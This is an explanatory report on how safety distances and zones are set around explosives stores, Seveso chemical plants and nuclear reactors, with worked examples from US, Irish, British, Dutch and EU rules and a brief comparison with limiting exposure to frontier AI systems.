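# Safety distances around hazardous plants, and what could take their place for AI

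## What does a safety distance do?

A safety distance is the space that planners keep between a hazardous site and the homes, schools or other places where people gather. Armies keep one around their ammunition stores, and governments ask for one around chemical plants and nuclear reactors. The distance is meant to protect people nearby once an accident has happened and every precaution at the site has failed, but it does nothing to prevent the accident.

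Planners do not rely on safety distances alone. *Land Use Planning Guidelines in the Context of Article 12* (Christou, Struckl and Biermann, 2006), guidance for the EU's rules on major chemical accidents, treats land-use planning as one of several layers of protection, which also include the operator's technology and management and the emergency plan.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster specialists divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as a tank of chlorine. *Understanding disaster risk*, a reference page on the UN site PreventionWeb, defines exposure as the situation of people, housing and other assets located where a hazard can strike. A full chlorine tank in an empty desert is still a hazard, but nobody is exposed to it. Vulnerability is whatever makes exposed people and assets more likely to suffer when the hazard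 strikes. The *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015), from the UN's disaster-reduction office, UNISDR, treats disaster risk as a function of all three.

Safety distances and similar rules are exposure limits, because they cap how much a hazard can reach without changing the hazard itself. Suppose a town finds that its chlorine tank stands next to a school. It can reduce the hazard by storing less chlorine or fitting better valves. It can reduce the children's vulnerability by giving the school rooms that keep gas out. Or it can reduce their exposure by moving the school. A safety distance works only in the third way, so the tank holds as much chlorine as before and the children are just as vulnerable to it.

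### How harm weakens with distance

Explosives give the cleanest case. A detonation sends out a shock front, a sudden jump in air pressure that travels outward in all directions. As the front spreads it fills a larger and larger volume, and the pressure drops. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so a store eight times as large needs only twice the radius to spread its energy equally thin. That gives the cube-root rule:

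D = K × W^(1/3)

Here D is the distance in feet, W is the weight of explosive in pounds, and K is a number that depends on how much risk the rule-maker permits. The Department of Defense Explosives Safety Board's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2025), the US military standard, sets K at 40 for the distance to inhabited buildings when a store without an earth cover holds between 30,000 and 100,000 pounds. The cube root of 64,000 is 40, so a store of 64,000 pounds needs 40 × 40 = 1,600 feet, or about 490 metres. For 8,000 pounds, an eighth of the weight, the cube root is 20 and the blast distance is 800 feet, half as far.

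The same standard lists the pressure and damage to expect at various values of K. Applied to the 64,000-pound store, they come out like this:

| Distance from the store | K | Peak pressure (pounds per square inch) | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 ft | 6 | 27 | Ordinary buildings destroyed, people killed |
| 720 ft | 18 | 3.5 | Damage to buildings of around half their replacement cost or more |
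| 960 ft | 24 | 2.3 | Damage of about 20% of replacement cost |
| 1,600 ft | 40 | 1.2 | Damage of about 5%, some injuries from glass and debris |
| 4,000 ft | 100 | 0.3 | Large windows facing the blast still break |

Some harm still occurs beyond a safety distance. A 90-mile-an-hour wind, the most that many ordinary buildings are designed to withstand, presses on a wall with about 0.14 pounds per square inch, and the blast at 1,600 feet exerts more than eight times that pressure. People in buildings there have a high degree of protection from death or serious injury, but the Department of Defense Explosives Safety Board accepts that windows will break. The cube root in the distance formula comes from physics, while K reflects a decision about how much damage to accept.

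Other effects follow different rules, and the required distance is the longest one needed for any of them. Fragments of shell casing start out at thousands of feet per second and can kill a long way off. Distance mainly reduces how many land on a given patch of ground, so the Board sets the limit where there is one dangerous fragment per 600 square feet. For most stores between 451 and 30,000 pounds, this produces a flat minimum of 1,250 feet, whatever the cube root gives. The 800 feet for 8,000 pounds is therefore enough only in certain cases, such as uncased explosive in the open. Above 250,000 pounds the Board also raises K to 50, so a store of 500,000 pounds needs 3,969 feet instead of the roughly 3,175 that K = 40 would give.

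Heat and gas also weaken with distance. Radiant heat from a fire spreads over a wider area as it travels, and a toxic cloud mixes with clean air as it drifts. Radiation from a fixed source thins out much as heat does. Radioactive material in a plume disperses and decays on the way, and regulators base the distances around reactors on an assumed release of such material. Christou and colleagues write that risks "usually diminish with distance".

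### How distance buys time

Distance also gives people more time to get away or take shelter. This doesn't help near an explosion, where blast and fragments arrive almost at once. Using explosions as their example, Christou and colleagues conclude that people close to a site should be protected more by land-use planning than by emergency plans.

To prevent second-degree burns from fires, the Department of Defense Explosives Safety Board limits exposure to t = 200 × q^(−1.46), where t is the time in seconds and q is the heat falling on a person in kilowatts per square metre. The limit is about 7 seconds at 10 kilowatts per square metre and about 19 seconds at 5. Halving the heat nearly triples the time, so by reducing the heat, distance also gives people more time to get away.

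With toxic gas the clock matters even more, as a formula in the Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance on technical land-use planning advice* makes plain. The Authority is Ireland's regulator for major chemical hazards, and the guidance is a consultation draft. For chlorine it uses

Pr = −11.45 + 1.93 × ln(C^1.04 × t)

where C is the concentration in parts per million, t is the time in minutes, and Pr is a score that converts into the share of people killed (2.67 means 1%, 5 means 50%). Put in 125 parts per million and ten minutes, and about 1% of the people outdoors die. Leave them there for thirty minutes and the figure is about 42%.

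Distance also delays the cloud's arrival. The Authority models a typical day with a wind of 5 metres per second and certain night conditions with 2 metres per second. At the lower speed the gas takes more than eight minutes to cover a kilometre. It then has to seep into ordinary buildings, where the Authority assumes the air changes only two or two and a half times an hour, but neither delay helps a person who gets no warning.

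### Individual and societal risk

Chemical regulators often turn all this into probabilities, and they need two. The first is individual risk, the yearly chance that a person who stays at a given spot is killed or seriously hurt by an accident at the site. The Health and Safety Authority counts only deaths, and assumes the person is always there and indoors 90% of the time. It then draws lines on a map through places of equal risk and uses them to advise on what to build where.

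Suppose a plant has one possible accident, which happens once in 100,000 years and kills one in ten of the people at a certain spot. The individual risk there is 1/100,000 × 1/10, or one in a million per year, whether the spot holds a farmhouse with four residents or a block of flats with 500. But the accident would kill about 50 people in the flats and probably nobody in the farmhouse. Societal risk, the chance that one accident harms many people at once, is therefore higher for the flats.

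The Authority first estimates it by multiplying the frequency of the accident, in chances per million years, by the number of deaths. The flats score 10 × 50 = 500 and the farmhouse 10 × 0.4 = 4. In the draft's own example, an accident that kills 120 people once in a million years scores the same as one that kills 12 people once in 100,000 years. It is debatable whether those two are equally bad, and a single score cannot settle it, so in larger cases the Authority wants a curve that plots the frequency of accidents against the number of deaths. It always advises against a development whose total score is above 10,000. This limit is consistent with a British criterion that the draft cites, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely more than once in 5,000 years. Once in 5,000 years is 200 chances per million years, and 200 × 50 = 10,000.

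A wider safety distance lowers the individual risk at the nearest house. How much it lowers societal risk depends on how many people live beyond it, and a tower block just outside the boundary can cancel much of the benefit.

### Four properties of distance

Distance weakens the effects of an accident passively, meaning that nobody has to act when it happens. The 1,600 feet are still there with the alarm disconnected and the night shift asleep. Distance also gives people time to escape, but this helps only those who notice the danger and move. When the Health and Safety Authority assumes 60 seconds of exposure to a long fire, it assumes that people retreat.

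A safety distance can also be calculated in advance. An official who knows the quantity can work out the gap before anything is built, and another official using the same rule will get the same answer. *Experimental and Theoretical Basis of QDs* (van der Voort, Ferran and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the basis of NATO's distance tables for ammunition and compared them with more recent tests and analysis, so people can check the numbers as well as apply them. The method works for harm that weakens as it spreads, but not for things that travel under their own power. The Department of Defense Explosives Safety Board, for example, tells planners to disregard how far a rocket or missile motor might fly if it ignites, because the board considers distances that long impractical.

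The third property is independence from the operator's own safety systems. An empty field does not share a power supply, a maintenance budget or a manager with the plant, so a failure that disables both the valves and the alarms leaves the field unchanged. However, the size of the field may depend on those same systems. The cube-root rule assumes that the explosion happens and calculates only how far it reaches. A risk-based method also estimates how often the accident will happen, so good equipment can justify a shorter distance. For example, the Health and Safety Authority assumes fewer leaks from tanks with double containment. If that assumption is wrong, the distance is too short, but it still gives some protection after the tank has failed.

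Last, removing a safety distance is slow and visible. Somebody has to build on the land, which generally takes a planning application and months of construction in full view. In Ireland the regulator's advice goes on the public planning file, where neighbours and journalists can read it. The Department of Defense Explosives Safety Board requires somebody to monitor closed land for any change if a danger area extends onto it past a base's boundary and the military has left it out of the protection rules. A developer can still erode the distance by splitting a large scheme into phases that are each acceptable alone, so the Health and Safety Authority reserves the right to object to the total. Distance is also slow to create. Christou and colleagues allow up to 30 years for planning around a plant to have its full effect, and up to 50 for the largest schemes.

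### Why compare this with AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with limited human direction by using software tools, for example to send emails, change files or make payments. A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. A developer's safeguards can fail, as a chemical plant's can, and it then matters how many people and systems the failure reaches. For a chlorine tank, that depends partly on how far away people are. Distance offers little protection from a model that people can use from anywhere with an internet connection, since most of the harm it could do does not lessen with distance. Possible replacements for distance include keeping models out of power grids and payment systems, restricting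 who gets access to a model, and narrowing what an agent has permission to do. All of these are exposure limits, and each can be judged by how many of the four properties it shares with an empty field.

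## How do the Seveso rules keep homes and hazardous plants apart?

The European Union's rules on safety distances around chemical plants come from the Seveso Directive, its law on major chemical accidents. The directive is named after the Italian town where a plant released a cloud containing dioxin in 1976. The current version, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), applies to sites that hold dangerous substances above certain quantities, in an upper or a lower tier depending on how much they hold. As with any EU directive, each member state writes its own law to achieve the directive's aim, so regulators in different countries work out the distances in different ways.

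### What Article 13 requires

Article 13, on land-use planning, requires member states to control where new sites go, changes to existing sites, and new building near a site if it could make a major accident more likely or its consequences worse. The rules therefore apply to a company that wants to build a chlorine works or add a tank to one, and to a developer who wants to build flats next to it.

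In each case planners must take account of the need, "in the long term", to keep "appropriate safety distances" between the site and homes, public buildings and recreation areas. The same applies to major transport routes, as far as possible. For sensitive natural areas, planners can use distance or some other form of protection.

Article 13 does not give a distance in metres or define "appropriate". It also imposes only a duty to take account of the need for distance, which is weaker than a duty to keep that distance. The EU's highest court had to rule on what the difference means in practice.

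Christou and colleagues interpret "in the long term" as at least five to ten years. They also conclude that the land-use rule does not apply retrospectively, only when somebody wants to change something. If a row of houses has stood beside a refinery since 1930, the rule doesn't force anyone to move the houses or the refinery. Some countries, including France, have separate programmes for homes that are already too close.

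### From Article 12 to Article 13

The first Seveso Directive, from 1982, had no rule on land use. After the 1984 accidents in Bhopal and Mexico City, the member states' ministers asked for one, and it became Article 12 of the second directive in 1996. When legislators amended that directive in 2003, they also told the European Commission to draw up guidelines and a database of accident scenarios. The guidance by Christou and colleagues came out of this. They write that the database is meant to give regulators consistent data to start from, not to make distances the same across the EU.

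Article 13 replaced Article 12 in 2012 and kept most of it, including the three things that member states must control. It changed "appropriate distances" to "appropriate safety distances". It also took natural areas out of the list that includes homes and allowed other kinds of protection for those areas. Operators, the companies that run the sites, must now supply enough information about the risks for planners to make a decision, but operators of lower-tier sites have to do this only when the authority asks.

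### When technical measures can replace distance

An existing site may have no room for a safety distance. Article 13 therefore allows for additional technical measures so that the risk to people does not rise. For example, the authority might allow a developer to build homes near an old gas depot if the operator buries the tanks or stores less gas.

Christou and colleagues accept a measure in place of distance only if it reduces the likelihood or consequences of an accident as effectively as distance would. Inspectors must be able to verify the measure for as long as the planning decision lasts, which may be decades. It must also be enforceable, which rules out measures that rely entirely on how people behave. A fire-resistant wall would probably pass because its effect is easy to see, but a commitment by night staff to check the valves every hour would not.

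The operator also has to meet the ordinary safety standard before any additional measure counts. Otherwise a badly run plant could get credit for doing what was already required. For plants that already use the best available technology and still pose too much risk, the remaining options are to hold less of the hazardous substance or to act outside the site, by restricting building or putting up physical barriers.

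For new sites, Christou and colleagues want authorities to seek a safety distance rather than replace it with technical measures. A company still looking for land can choose another location.

### Tables, worst cases and risk contours

The simplest way to set a distance is to look it up in a table. An official finds the type of plant, or the substance and its quantity, and reads off the number of metres, as the military does for explosives. Britain uses a fixed distance like this around large petrol depots. After the explosion at the Buncefield depot in 2005, the regulator added a zone that extends 150 metres from the walls built around the tanks to catch spills. Tables are quick to use and leave little to argue about. But they don't account for the plant's design or safety equipment, so the people who write them tend to choose long distances to be safe. Christou and colleagues recommend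 a detailed analysis instead wherever practicable.

With the consequence-based method, experts choose the worst accident they consider credible and calculate how far away it could kill or permanently injure people. Planners then restrict building within that distance, on the reasoning that protection against the worst accident also protects against all smaller ones. The method avoids estimates of how often a tank bursts, which is useful because such estimates are uncertain. But experts still have to judge likelihood when they decide which accidents are too improbable to be "credible".

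The risk-based method quantifies that judgement. Analysts estimate how often each possible accident would happen and how far its effects would reach, then combine the results to draw contours, or lines of equal individual risk, around the site.

A simplified plant shows how far apart the results can be. Suppose it has two possible accidents:

- A valve leaks once in 10,000 years, and the gas kills people up to 200 metres away.
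- The tank bursts once in 500,000 years, and the gas kills people up to 1,000 metres away.

In both cases the wind carries the gas over any given spot one time in ten. Under the consequence-based method, a planner will restrict building within 1,000 metres if they consider a burst credible, but only within 200 metres if they consider it too unlikely.

With the risk-based method, the leak contributes 100 × 1/10 = 10 deaths per million years at any spot within 200 metres, and the burst contributes 2 × 1/10 = 0.2 at any spot within 1,000 metres. The total risk is 10.2 per million per year within 200 metres and 0.2 from 200 to 1,000 metres, so the one-in-a-million contour lies at 200 metres. If the analysts then revise their estimate and assume that the tank bursts once in 50,000 years, the risk between 200 and 1,000 metres rises to 2 per million. The contour moves out to 1,000 metres, although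 the plant hasn't changed. Real contours move more smoothly, because a real cloud thins out gradually.

Regulators do revise such estimates. In March 2026 Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA) opened a consultation on changes to its method. The cover note to the draft, *Amendments to Guidance on Technical Land-use Planning* (2026), lists them. For large tanks of liquefied gas, the HSA wants to assume a serious leak once in 10,000 years instead of once in 100,000, which makes the resulting fires and explosions ten times as frequent in the calculation. It is also correcting an error in the figures for warehouses of dangerous substances, which lowers the frequency of a fire that burns the whole stock from 5 in 10,000 years to 5 in 100,000. Other things being equal, the contours would move outwards around the tanks and inwards around the warehouses.

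Planners may not see how uncertain a contour is. According to Christou and colleagues, they usually base their decisions on a single, cautious best estimate with no range around it.

Some regulators start from the plant instead. They require the operator to use state-of-the-art technology so that no conceivable accident would cause harm beyond the fence, and add a zone around the site for typical accidents in case this fails. Germany is the usual example. *Implementing Art.12 of the Seveso II Directive* (Basta, Struckl and Christou, 2008) surveyed the member states and found four approaches, which it links to each country's regulations, geography, economy and history of accidents. *Benchmark of European practices for land-use planning around Seveso establishments* (Salvi, Caillard and colleagues, 2022) reports a newer comparison, commissioned by the authorities in Belgium's Walloon region,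 which also found differences between countries and regions as well as common points.

### Contours in Ireland, Britain and the Netherlands

The HSA draws three contours around a site, where the yearly chance of death is 10, 1 and 0.1 in a million. These contours mark the outer edges of the inner, middle and outer zones.

The HSA is stricter about new sites. A new plant may not expose any member of the public to a yearly risk above one in a million, or anyone at an off-site workplace to more than five in a million. Around an existing plant, the HSA does not advise against ordinary homes in the middle zone, where the risk is between one and ten in a million. A developer may therefore build a house where the risk is three in a million, even though a new plant may not expose an existing house to that risk.

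It is not clear whether the Health and Safety Authority (HSA) has adopted the draft, which still has a blank for its publication date. In June 2026 the HSA's *Land Use Planning* web page still had the old wording about "generic" advice, which the HSA wants to remove. This suggests that Version 2, published in February 2023, was still in force then, though the page may have been out of date. The three contours are probably the same in both versions, because the HSA does not list them among its changes.

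Britain has left the EU, but its regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), still works to the planning rules that put the directive into British law. HSE draws its contours at 10, 1 and 0.3 chances per million per year. These figures are close to the Irish ones but measure a different risk, the chance of receiving a "dangerous dose" or worse. A dangerous dose severely distresses everybody exposed to it, sends some people to hospital and kills about 1%.

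The difference has a large effect on the map. A person on HSE's one-in-a-million contour has a one-in-a-million chance of a dose that may or may not be fatal. Their chance of death would be about one in 100 million if every such dose were only just dangerous, and one in a million if every one were fatal. The true figure lies in between, so for the same accidents and assumptions the British contour is further from the plant than the Irish contour with the same number. Either country's outermost contour could be further out, because the Irish one is drawn at a lower risk, 0.1 in a million compared with the British 0.3.

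In the Netherlands, one in a million is a legal limit. Under a 2004 decree on external safety, authorities could not allow homes, schools or hospitals where the yearly chance of death was higher. For less sensitive buildings, such as small offices, the same figure was a target, and authorities could depart from it with good reason. The Dutch calculation assumes a person who is always there and unprotected, which again puts the contour further out than the Irish assumption of a resident who is mostly indoors.

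The Environment and Planning Act replaced these rules on 1 January 2024. It kept the ban on homes inside the one-in-a-million risk contour and added consequence-based "attention areas" for fires, explosions and toxic clouds. An attention area covers the land where an accident could seriously harm people even indoors, unless the building has extra protection. Homes are allowed there under conditions. The municipality has to consider how many people an accident could harm and may require stronger construction.

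### The British matrix at work

HSE's advice on a proposed development depends on both the zone it falls in and its sensitivity level, which ranges from Level 1 for ordinary workplaces to Level 4 for large hospitals and football grounds. The advice is always either "advise against" or "do not advise against".

Three developments might be proposed near the same plant: a warehouse with 60 staff on two floors, 25 homes on one hectare, and a primary school on one hectare.

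| Proposal | Level | In the inner zone | In the middle zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, 60 staff | 1 | Does not advise against | Does not advise against |
| 25 homes | 2 | Advises against | Does not advise against |
| Primary school | 3 | Advises against | Advises against |

HSE accepts the warehouse because its staff are fit and somebody can organise them in an emergency. Residents are harder to organise, and small children may be especially vulnerable and hard to evacuate. HSE would accept the warehouse, the homes and the school in the outer zone. It opposes Level 4 proposals in every zone, and the school would be Level 4 if its site were larger than 1.4 hectares.

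Size also affects the level in the other rows. A 31st home would raise the estate to Level 3, and HSE would then advise against the estate in the middle zone too. Putting the 25 homes on half a hectare would have the same effect, because the density would exceed 40 homes per hectare. A warehouse with 100 or more people in one building moves up to Level 2, partly for reasons of fairness, since these workers bear the risk without any direct benefit from it. The same building stays at Level 1 if it is on the hazardous site.

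Many sites lie across a boundary. HSE normally treats such a site as if it were in the zone nearer the plant. It uses the zone farther away if less than 10% of the land is in the nearer one, or if that part contains only gardens, car parks and the like. The 25 homes would therefore be acceptable with 5% of their land in the inner zone, but not with 15%, unless the 15% were all gardens.

The rules also allow some leeway for extending existing buildings. Suppose the primary school already stands in the middle zone and wants a new classroom that adds 8% more pupils. Because the increase is no more than 10%, HSE treats the extension as one level lower, at Level 2, and does not advise against it. In the inner zone, HSE would still advise against it.

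Developers may be able to get around the thresholds by splitting a large scheme into small applications. HSE puts a development of one or two homes at Level 1, which it accepts even in the inner zone. It will advise against a single application for 24 homes there, but twelve separate applications for two homes each could all get through. HSE's software can't detect this. Under government guidance, planning authorities should watch for split schemes and consult HSE when they find them.

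Another weakness is that the contours understate the risk if the operator neglects safety, because HSE assumes that the operator has taken every reasonably practicable precaution, as the law requires. HSE is more cautious about quantities, and assumes that the site holds as much of each substance as its permit allows, even if the tanks are half empty.

### Who does what

Regulators rely on operators for information about their sites. Operators of upper-tier sites must write a safety report that identifies possible major accidents and explains how the company prevents them and limits their effects. In Ireland the operator must also notify the HSA of the dangerous substances on the site, and the HSA uses this information to draw its zones. In Britain a company needs consent to hold hazardous substances above certain quantities, and HSE works out its zones from the details in the application.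 HSE can also recommend conditions on the consent, such as a limit on what the company stores or a requirement to bring a substance in by tanker instead of keeping it on site.

The safety authority uses the facts about a plant to set a consultation distance around it, and tells the planning authority which area this covers. Planners must ask the safety authority for advice before they allow certain kinds of building in that area. In Britain these include any new housing, shops of more than 250 square metres and offices of more than 500 square metres.

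The planning authority, usually the local council, makes the decision. It has to weigh HSE's advice against the town's other needs, such as housing and jobs, and may reject that advice. HSE cannot refuse a planning application. If a council in England or Wales intends to approve something that HSE has advised against, it must tell HSE first, and HSE can ask a government minister to take over the decision, though it very rarely does. In Scotland the council notifies the Scottish ministers.

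The advice has more force than its legal status suggests. An English court held in 1999 that councils are not bound by such advice but should give it "great weight". HSE also cites an external review from 2000, which concluded that its risk policies were largely upheld when developers appealed.

The division of work depends on planners understanding the advice. The HSA originally meant to give councils general advice for each site and leave them to apply it to individual proposals. It says this is not happening, and it now intends to keep advising on specific proposals when councils ask.

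Neither regulator reviews past decisions. The HSA told an Irish planning authority in a letter that its advice is only for assessing new development. HSE gives no advice on an application after the council has decided it, even if the council should have consulted it. It is then up to the council to consider whether to withdraw the permission.

### The Mücksch ruling

The chemical company Merck runs a plant in Darmstadt, Germany, that uses chlorine. Franz Mücksch owned a scrapyard about 250 metres away and wanted permission to build a garden centre there. Shops, workshops and a hotel already stood around the site. The garden centre would have 9,368 square metres of sales area, 1,340 of them outdoors, according to Germany's Federal Administrative Court (BVerwG 2012).

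The city had no development plan for the area. Under German building law, a project in such an area was permissible if it fitted in with its surroundings, had access to utilities and met the requirements for healthy living and working conditions. The city concluded that it had to approve the project and could not consider the distance from Merck, so it gave preliminary permission. Merck objected. An expert report for the city then mapped how far the plant's hazards reached, and the whole plot lay within that area. Two lower courts ruled for Mücksch, and the Federal Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what EU law required.

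In *Land Hessen v Franz Mücksch OHG* (2011), the CJEU had to decide whether an office that only issues building permits must consider distance. The German government argued that distance is mainly a matter for general planning and should be considered for individual permits only in exceptional cases. The judges disagreed, reasoning that authorities could easily avoid the duty if the lack of a plan were an excuse. They held that the permit office must consider the distance if the planners haven't.

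Merck also argued that the directive prohibited any new public building inside the appropriate distance. The judges rejected this too, because the directive only requires authorities to "take account" of the distance. They did not read "in the long term" as a ban on making things worse. In their view, the phrase means that authorities should keep distances where they exist and work towards them where they don't. Authorities cannot impose the distance on buildings that predate it.

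A city may approve a garden centre that is too close to a chemical plant, but only after assessing the danger. A national law that requires approval even when nobody has assessed the danger is contrary to the directive. The judges left the German courts to interpret German building law, as far as possible, in a way that allows for the assessment.

In Mücksch, the CJEU left member states free to choose how to calculate the distance, which authority considers it, at what stage, and how much weight to give it. The court listed factors that may matter in a particular case, including the substances involved, the likelihood and consequences of an accident, how intensively the public will use the new building, and how easily emergency teams can work there. Authorities may also take social and economic factors into account. In 2006 Christou and colleagues had written that other considerations could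 not overrule the land-use requirement. Since Mücksch, that is true of the duty to assess the distance, but other considerations can outweigh the distance itself.

The existing shops mattered because the judges did not require a refusal where several comparable buildings already stood about as close to the plant and the new one would not oblige the operator to take further precautions. HSE, by contrast, follows the principle that buildings which are already closer should not affect its advice on a new one. It also puts any shop with more than 5,000 square metres of floor space at Level 3, so it would have advised against the garden centre in the inner or middle zone. A British council could still have approved it.

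For German industry, the ruling meant that disputes over distance could come up in every permit. *Consultation Distances as a New Killer Argument*, an article in the trade magazine Chemie Technik, describes how the authorities had until then applied the EU rule only through the planning section of the pollution-control act. In Darmstadt, Merck's objection held up the land sale as well as the building, because the buyer's contract was to take effect only once the permission was final.

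## How are distances and emergency zones around nuclear reactors set?

Nuclear regulators, much like chemical regulators, start by assuming an accident and working out how far the harm would reach. The main hazard in a reactor is its stock of fission products, the radioactive atoms that form when uranium splits. In normal operation, nearly all of them stay inside the fuel. If the fuel melts, some escape as gases and fine particles, which the wind can carry for many miles.

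### The 1950 formula

In 1950 advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency that ran the country's nuclear programme, proposed a rule of thumb for the distance between a reactor and the public:

R = 0.01 × √P

R is the distance in miles and P is the reactor's thermal power, the heat it produces, in kilowatts. A reactor with a thermal power of 3,000 megawatts, or 3 million kilowatts, can generate about 1,000 megawatts of electricity. The square root of 3 million is about 1,732, so the distance is about 17 miles, or 28 kilometres. For a 10-megawatt research reactor, it is one mile.

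Because the radius grows with the square root of the power, the area inside the circle grows in proportion to the power. Every extra 1,000 megawatts of heat adds about 314 square miles, so the 3,000-megawatt reactor needs about 940, a little less than the land area of Rhode Island. Few power companies could have kept that much land empty, and those that could would have had to build far from their customers.

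The formula uses only the reactor's power. An official could apply it without knowing anything else about the plant, as with the tables for explosives, but a company could not shorten the required distance by building a safer reactor.

### What the containment building changed

A containment building is a strong, nearly airtight shell of steel or concrete around the reactor. If the fuel melts, the fission products have to leak through the shell before the wind can carry them off. If the shell leaks 0.1% of the air inside it per day, about one part in 12,000 of whatever is airborne in the building gets out over two hours.

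The safety distance can be much shorter if the release is smaller. British regulators assume that the dose from a drifting release falls with distance to the power of 1.5. On that assumption, a release 1,000 times smaller gives the same dose at a hundredth of the distance, because 100^1.5 = 1,000, so 17 miles would become about 300 yards. Real calculations are more complicated, but this is the main reason regulators could accept reactors much closer to towns than the 1950 formula allowed.

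However, the short distance now depends on the containment. If the containment fails, people just outside the fence have no extra distance to protect them.

The AEC had to decide how much credit to give for such safeguards. In February 1961 it published draft siting criteria with a worked example for a hypothetical reactor, and many commenters objected to the example. They thought its fixed numbers made the criteria rigid and put too much weight on isolation, with little prospect that engineering could ever replace it. The AEC removed the example and published its calculations separately, as it explained in *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962). The final rule became Part 100 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 100). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, still applies it.

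### Part 100 step by step

The applicant first assumes a source term, the amount and kind of radioactive material that escapes. It must be based on a major accident at least as hazardous as any credible one, which in practice has meant a substantial meltdown of the core. The AEC's separate technical document, TID-14844, assumed that all the radioactive noble gases, half the iodine and 1% of the solid fission products escape from the fuel. The applicant then uses the containment's expected leak rate and the weather at the site to calculate the dose at each distance.

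Part 100 gives doses in rem, a unit that measures radiation by the harm it does to the body. An average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from natural and medical sources. The rule uses 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid, the gland that absorbs radioactive iodine. The 25 rem figure matches the emergency dose that radiation workers could receive once in their lives without having it counted in their exposure record. The Atomic Energy Commission stressed that both figures were reference values for comparing sites, not acceptable emergency doses for the public.

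The applicant uses them to draw three boundaries. The wording has changed little since 1962, according to *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations.

- **Exclusion area.** A person who stands on its edge for the first two hours of the release must not receive more than 25 rem, or 300 rem to the thyroid. The operator controls everything that happens inside and can remove people. Roads and railways may cross the area, but normally nobody lives there.
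- **Low population zone.** A person who stays on its outer edge for as long as the radioactive cloud takes to pass must not receive more than the same doses. People may live in the zone if there are few enough of them that the authorities could probably protect them in time.
- **Population centre distance.** The nearest edge of any densely populated centre with more than about 25,000 residents must be at least one and one-third times as far away as the outer edge of the low population zone.

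Suppose the calculated dose is 25 rem at half a mile after two hours, and 25 rem at three miles for someone who stays until the cloud has passed. The exclusion area must then extend at least half a mile and the low population zone at least three miles, and the nearest town of 25,000 must be at least four miles away. Halving the containment's leak rate halves the doses. Using the 1.5 power from earlier, each boundary then moves in to about 63% of its old distance, and the town could be two and a half miles away.

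The AEC set no maximum density for the low population zone, because whether people can get out in time depends on the number and size of the roads, how well the authorities have planned, and where in the zone people live. The applicant must decide where a population centre begins by where people actually live, not by city limits. A very large city may require more than the minimum distance.

The AEC had two reasons for adding the third boundary. First, it wanted to keep the total dose across a large city low, and limits on the dose to one person do not do that. Second, it accepted that an accident worse than the assumed one was conceivable, though highly improbable, and that protecting a large population might then not be feasible. The extra third of the distance is therefore partly a safeguard in case the assumed accident is not severe enough. The AEC had found at several projects that a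 distance requirement of this kind would roughly meet both aims, and it did not calculate the distance exactly.

At a site with more than one reactor, the boundaries depend on whether an accident in one could affect the safety of another. If the reactors are independent, the applicant draws the boundaries for each one and uses their combined outline. If they are not, the applicant must assume that all of them release their fission products at once, unless it can justify assuming a smaller release.

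A newer part of the rule covers power reactors whose owners applied on or after 10 January 1997. It keeps the three boundaries and the factor of one and one-third but takes its dose criteria from the NRC's general licensing rules.

### Limits on population density

Part 100 sets no maximum population density for the wider area. According to the eCFR's *Non-seismic siting criteria*, reactors "should be located away from very densely populated centers", and areas of low density are "generally, preferred". After considering safety, environmental, economic or other factors, the NRC may accept a site in a denser area if it is away from a very densely populated centre.

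For large reactors, the NRC's Regulatory Guide 4.7 has long recommended a population density of no more than 500 people per square mile, averaged over any radius out to 20 miles. That allows about 39,000 people within five miles and about 630,000 within 20. Because this is guidance, the NRC can still accept a denser site.

Britain has had population density limits for reactor sites since the 1960s and uses them to rule sites out. *Land Use Planning and the Siting of Nuclear Installations*, written by the Health and Safety Executive's nuclear inspectors when the government was choosing sites for new power stations, describes the method. Inspectors count the people in bands one kilometre wide, out to 30 kilometres, and divide each count by r^1.5, where r is the distance in kilometres to the middle of the band. So 1,000 people at 4 kilometres count as 125, and 1,000 people at 25 kilometres count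 as 8. The weights fall with distance roughly as the dose from a plume does.

The inspectors then add up the weighted numbers from the centre outwards and compare the running total with a limit. The limit is the total that an evenly spread population would produce, starting one kilometre from the reactor. For the whole circle they assume 417 people per square kilometre, and for any 30-degree sector 1,667. Out to a distance of R kilometres, the limits are:

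- whole circle: 1,668π × (√R − 1)
- one sector: 1,667π × (√R − 1) / 3

One sector may therefore contain up to a third of the weighted total allowed for the whole circle. The separate sector limit matters because a plume travels downwind and may expose one town heavily and miss the others.

HSE gives the example of a hypothetical power station with a town to its north-east. In the sector between 30 and 60 degrees, 2,249 people live one to two kilometres away and 4,945 live two to three kilometres away. After weighting, they count as 1,224 and 1,251, or 2,475 in total, which is 1.94 times the sector limit of 1,278 at three kilometres. The site passes the test for the whole circle, where the weighted total is 3,148 against a limit of 3,836 (a ratio of 0.82), but it fails the sector test because of the town.

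The inspectors apply this test without any knowledge of the reactor. They consider its design later, when the company applies for a licence, and a good design cannot make up for surroundings that are too crowded. The one exception is a site that exceeds the limit only in places, which may remain viable if the company puts the reactor on another part of the land. HSE described the policy as "a measure of prudence" on top of the strict safety rules for operators.

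The British limit for the whole circle is equivalent to about 1,080 people per square mile, roughly twice the American guideline, but Britain enforces its limit more strictly.

People may also move near a reactor after it opens. Several commenters on the AEC's draft pointed out that it did not explain how population growth might affect an approved site. The AEC replied that it considered likely growth as far as it could, and that its criteria tended to require enough isolation to prevent any immediate problem. In Britain, councils consult the nuclear regulator about proposed buildings near a reactor to keep the population from climbing steadily after the site is licensed.

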